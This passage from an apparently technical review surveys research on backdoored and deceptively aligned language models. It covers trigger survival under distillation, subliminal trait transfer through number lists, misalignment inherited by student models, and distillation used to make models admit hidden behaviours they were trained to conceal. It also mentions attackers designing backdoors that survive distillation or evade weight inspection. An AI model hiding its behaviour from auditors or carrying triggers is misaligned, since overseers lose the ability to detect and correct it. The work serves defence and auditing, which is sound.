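In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six backdoored Llama 2 language models from a public benchmark, each of which answered harmful requests more readily when a trigger was present. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or word fragment).

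The researchers then made 300 harmful requests with the trigger. The teachers gave harmful answers to between 10.3% and 93.3% of them, and the students to between 0.7% and 5.7%. Without the trigger, the students' rates were between 1.3% and 4.3%. For three of the six backdoors, the trigger didn't raise the student's rate.

One of the six is close to the analogy because its trigger is a statement of the current year, which could indicate to a model that it is in use. Its teacher complied with 21.0% of triggered requests and its student with 5.7%, compared with 3.7% when the trigger was absent.

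De Muri and colleagues attribute the result to the rarity of the triggers, which appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. This agrees with the theory of the vote, in which a small sample of ordinary inputs usually misses the trigger. But they also show that an attacker who can anticipate the distillation data can design a backdoor that often survives.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (*Inherited or Learned?*, 2026) examined what happens when triggers get into the data. The teacher models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had 3 to 4 billion parameters and refused any request that contained a particular rare string. The student models had 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and learned from 3,000 prompts. Sumit and colleagues measured selectivity, the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the average refusal rate with six similar strings. When no prompt contained the trigger, the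 students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family.

When 150 of the 3,000 prompts ended with the trigger, the students did acquire the backdoor. To test whether the backdoor came from the teacher, Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using the fixed refusal for triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest.

| Family | Selectivity with a teacher | Selectivity without a teacher |
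| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | 0.805 | 0.771 |

In two of the three families, the 150 contaminated examples were almost enough by themselves. In the Qwen family, 60 triggered prompts had nearly no effect (selectivity 0.008), so this student tolerated more bad labels than the proof for the vote assumes. Sumit and colleagues didn't try smaller doses in the other two families.

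### Traits that pass through unrelated data

These backdoors have almost no effect on ordinary outputs. Other traits do, even when no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

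1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

Students often named the teacher's favorite animal as their own. Cloud and colleagues' partial explanation is that if teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher.

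The game's guarantee doesn't cover this case. In the game, each label is either right or wrong, and at most a fraction ε can be wrong. A cat-loving teacher's number lists are all acceptable answers, but their statistics differ slightly from those of the unmodified model's lists, so the teacher differs a little from that model on almost every input. ARC suggests that a defender could ignore unimportant parts of the output, such as differences in phrasing, but a student trained on the full output still learns from those parts.

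Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a network and leaves the network's own weights fixed. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got a transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model.

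Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control trained on unbiased number lists. The results for Pythia, a family of small open models, were as follows.

| Teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
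| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can transfer through number lists without shared starting weights, but the transfer is far weaker. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between the OLMo and Qwen families. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training.

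A defender who wants a clean reference should therefore avoid a student that shares its starting weights with the suspect model. Using different starting weights may not be enough, however. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when teacher and student were the same model if the student matched the teacher's probabilities instead of learning from number lists. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which traits crossed between model families through ordinary instruction data, even after researchers paraphrased the whole dataset.

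Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way as animal preferences. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a teacher on harmful answers in one narrow area, then distilled it on harmless prompts into a student that started from the same aligned model. The student became misaligned too, even when it wrote all the text itself and the teacher only supplied the probability of each token. The transfer was weaker when the student trained on the teacher's text. Distilling from an aligned teacher also restored a misaligned model's alignment.

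Starting the student from random weights may give the cleanest reference. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) studied models after "unlearning", training meant to remove an ability such as arithmetic. These models regained the ability quickly with a little further training, which suggests it was still in the weights. A randomly initialized student distilled from such a model behaved like its teacher but regained the ability much more slowly. Distillation had largely not transferred what the teacher's weights contained but its outputs didn't show.

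### Students that reveal what their teachers conceal

A student model can be useful even if it inherits the fault. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had a hidden behavior, such as a slight bias toward Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been further trained not to admit it. They distilled each version into a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B by training the copy on that version's answers to ordinary chat instructions.

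They then asked each model 50 questions, such as what makes it different from other AI assistants, and sampled four answers to each. Another model judged whether each answer admitted the hidden behavior. Under three system prompts that encouraged disclosure to different degrees, the teachers admitted it in about 4%, 7% and 22% of answers on average, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The students' figures are the highest rates reached at any checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

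A control shows that distillation alone doesn't explain the admissions. When the teacher had no hidden behavior, the student's admission rate stayed at or below 1.5% for 12 of the 14 behaviors. It reached 16.5% for the other two, but much of that was already present before distillation.

The students didn't seem to learn the behavior from training examples that displayed it, since removing all of those examples made no significant difference. One teacher's hidden behavior was to become more and more cheerful over a conversation, which a single answer can't show, yet its students described the behavior in more than 80% of answers to the most direct prompt.

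This undermines the vote, because the relearned copies share the fault and would agree with the suspect model, but it helps static detection. Prasanna and colleagues argue that a deceptive model faces a double bind. Either its misalignment passes to a weaker student, which may hide it less well, or it doesn't pass, and the developer gets a capable student without the misalignment. They tested the two halves of this argument only separately.

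The auditing gains were much smaller when the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a different base from the teacher's. An auditor, who wants the student to reveal hidden behavior, would therefore start from the teacher's base, while a runtime defender, who wants a clean reference, would start from a different one. Prasanna and colleagues also chose teachers that could describe their own hidden behavior, and they note that a model with a backdoor may not know about it. A deceptively aligned model would know its own aims, but researchers can't yet test the method on one because no existing test model reliably and strategically evades audits.

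For the second half, they taught students mathematics from strong teachers that also had a hidden animal preference. Training on fewer distinct examples, repeated to keep the total amount of training fixed, preserved the gain in mathematics and passed on much less of the preference. This resembles the vote's use of small samples, but it doesn't always help. When Tang and colleagues had students match a teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts passed on about 90% as much of the preference as 20,000 did.

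*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that finds and blocks inherited traits without a prior description of them. The method assumes that a trait shows up consistently across tasks, and the paper leaves traits that depend on a condition, such as backdoors, to future work.

### What relearning a network costs

The VC dimension guarantees are of little practical use for large networks. If the VC dimension d is 70 billion, the vote guarantees 99% confidence only when ε is below about one in 105 trillion, and each guess needs about 21 trillion labeled examples. ARC calls the VC bounds for neural networks notoriously weak.

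Prasanna and colleagues trained each student model on at most 32,000 examples, about 650 million times fewer than the bound requires. But the students were pretrained and could already do nearly everything the teacher could. To train on so few examples, the defender has to start from such a model and accept any faults it contains.

The students were also less accurate than their teachers. Sumit and colleagues tested their models on 798 multiple-choice questions from a standard knowledge benchmark. The Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end answered 57.0% correctly, and their students 37.2%. Teacher and student must have given different answers to at least 19.8% of the questions, and a defender who flagged every disagreement would have flagged those too. A larger student would probably do better but take more compute to train. None of these studies used a student's answer to judge whether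 a particular input was a trigger, so nobody has directly measured the false alarm rate of such a defense.

### Networks that nobody obfuscated

Theorem 5.5 relies on a carefully built obfuscated circuit, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. ARC thinks a network could still be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, because people still cannot follow most of what trained networks compute.

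The evidence suggests that researchers can identify some changes made to a network. Nief and colleagues found that a student network's new preference depended on a few positions in its input. Switching on the trained add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the standard system prompt recovered most of the effect. Khilar's comparison of weights also detected traces of backdoors, unless the attacker had trained against it. Both studies examined a small change to a known starting network. Deception that developed gradually over a long training run might not leave such a compact change.

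The same experiments show that training can create a trigger that nobody chose. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, while the student's system prompt called it ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, and in 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. Without this training, the rate was 8.9%.

Informal obfuscation, too, hinders only a defender who has to read the network. It could therefore block the defenses that suit the analogy best, leaving those that the analogy weakens.

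### Training records in place of the key

Christiano and colleagues point out that a developer worried about deceptive alignment has something like the secret key from the proof of Theorem 5.5, since they can observe all of training, including the data. In a 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton concluded that defenders should watch the data and the model during training to see when a backdoor enters.

Training records are weaker than a key in one respect, because a key lets the defender compute f(x*) exactly, while the records can't contain the answers of a cooperative model that never existed. But the records let the defender inspect earlier versions of the model and rerun parts of its training, and the distillation experiments indicate that both can help.

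Hidden behavior may be easier to find in checkpoints from partway through training. For some of the 14 behaviors, the students admitted to the behavior more often at first, then less often as distillation continued. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that the students learned the behavior before they learned to conceal it. An auditor with only the final checkpoint would have missed the peak. Prasanna and colleagues also recommend distilling a suspect model into its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, which has the same base model but is weaker. This is possible only if the developer has kept that checkpoint.

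Rerunning training on the recorded data can show where a behavior came from. Sumit and colleagues trained students without a teacher and found that the Llama and Gemma backdoors came mostly from the data. The trigger's position in the data also predicted where it would work in the students. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt also refused 44%, 84% or 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle, depending on the training run. Their students, whose data had the trigger only at the end, refused 10% to 14% of such prompts.

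Reading the data is less reliable. A person who inspected the filtered number lists would find nothing about cats. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher's lists began with each number, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models. Askin and colleagues found that, with the same teacher, the data controlled how much misalignment passed on, while the teacher determined which kinds of task it affected most. Useful records would therefore have to cover both the training data and the models that produced it.

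### Other versions of the game

ARC proposed four changes that might bring the game closer to deceptive alignment.

- **The original function comes from a dataset.** If the attacker may alter a share of the data, this is the data-poisoning problem that Hanneke, Chornomaz and their colleagues studied. It is the only one of the four with a developed theory.
- **The attacker chooses the trigger, subject to a condition that is expensive to check.** This would replace the random trigger with one that the model could select by reasoning. Nobody seems to have analyzed it.
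- **The attacker has a limited computing budget.** A polynomial-time limit, like the one Kaneko puts on poisoners, wouldn't help in the original game, because the attacker in Theorem 5.5 already meets it. A useful limit would have to be tighter, perhaps below the cost of obfuscating a circuit, and no published result seems to give one.
- **The defender sees a record of the attacker's computation.** This is the formal counterpart of keeping training records. It defeats the attack in Theorem 5.5, because the record would contain the key. Nobody seems to have shown whether a different attack could succeed even with its computation in full view.
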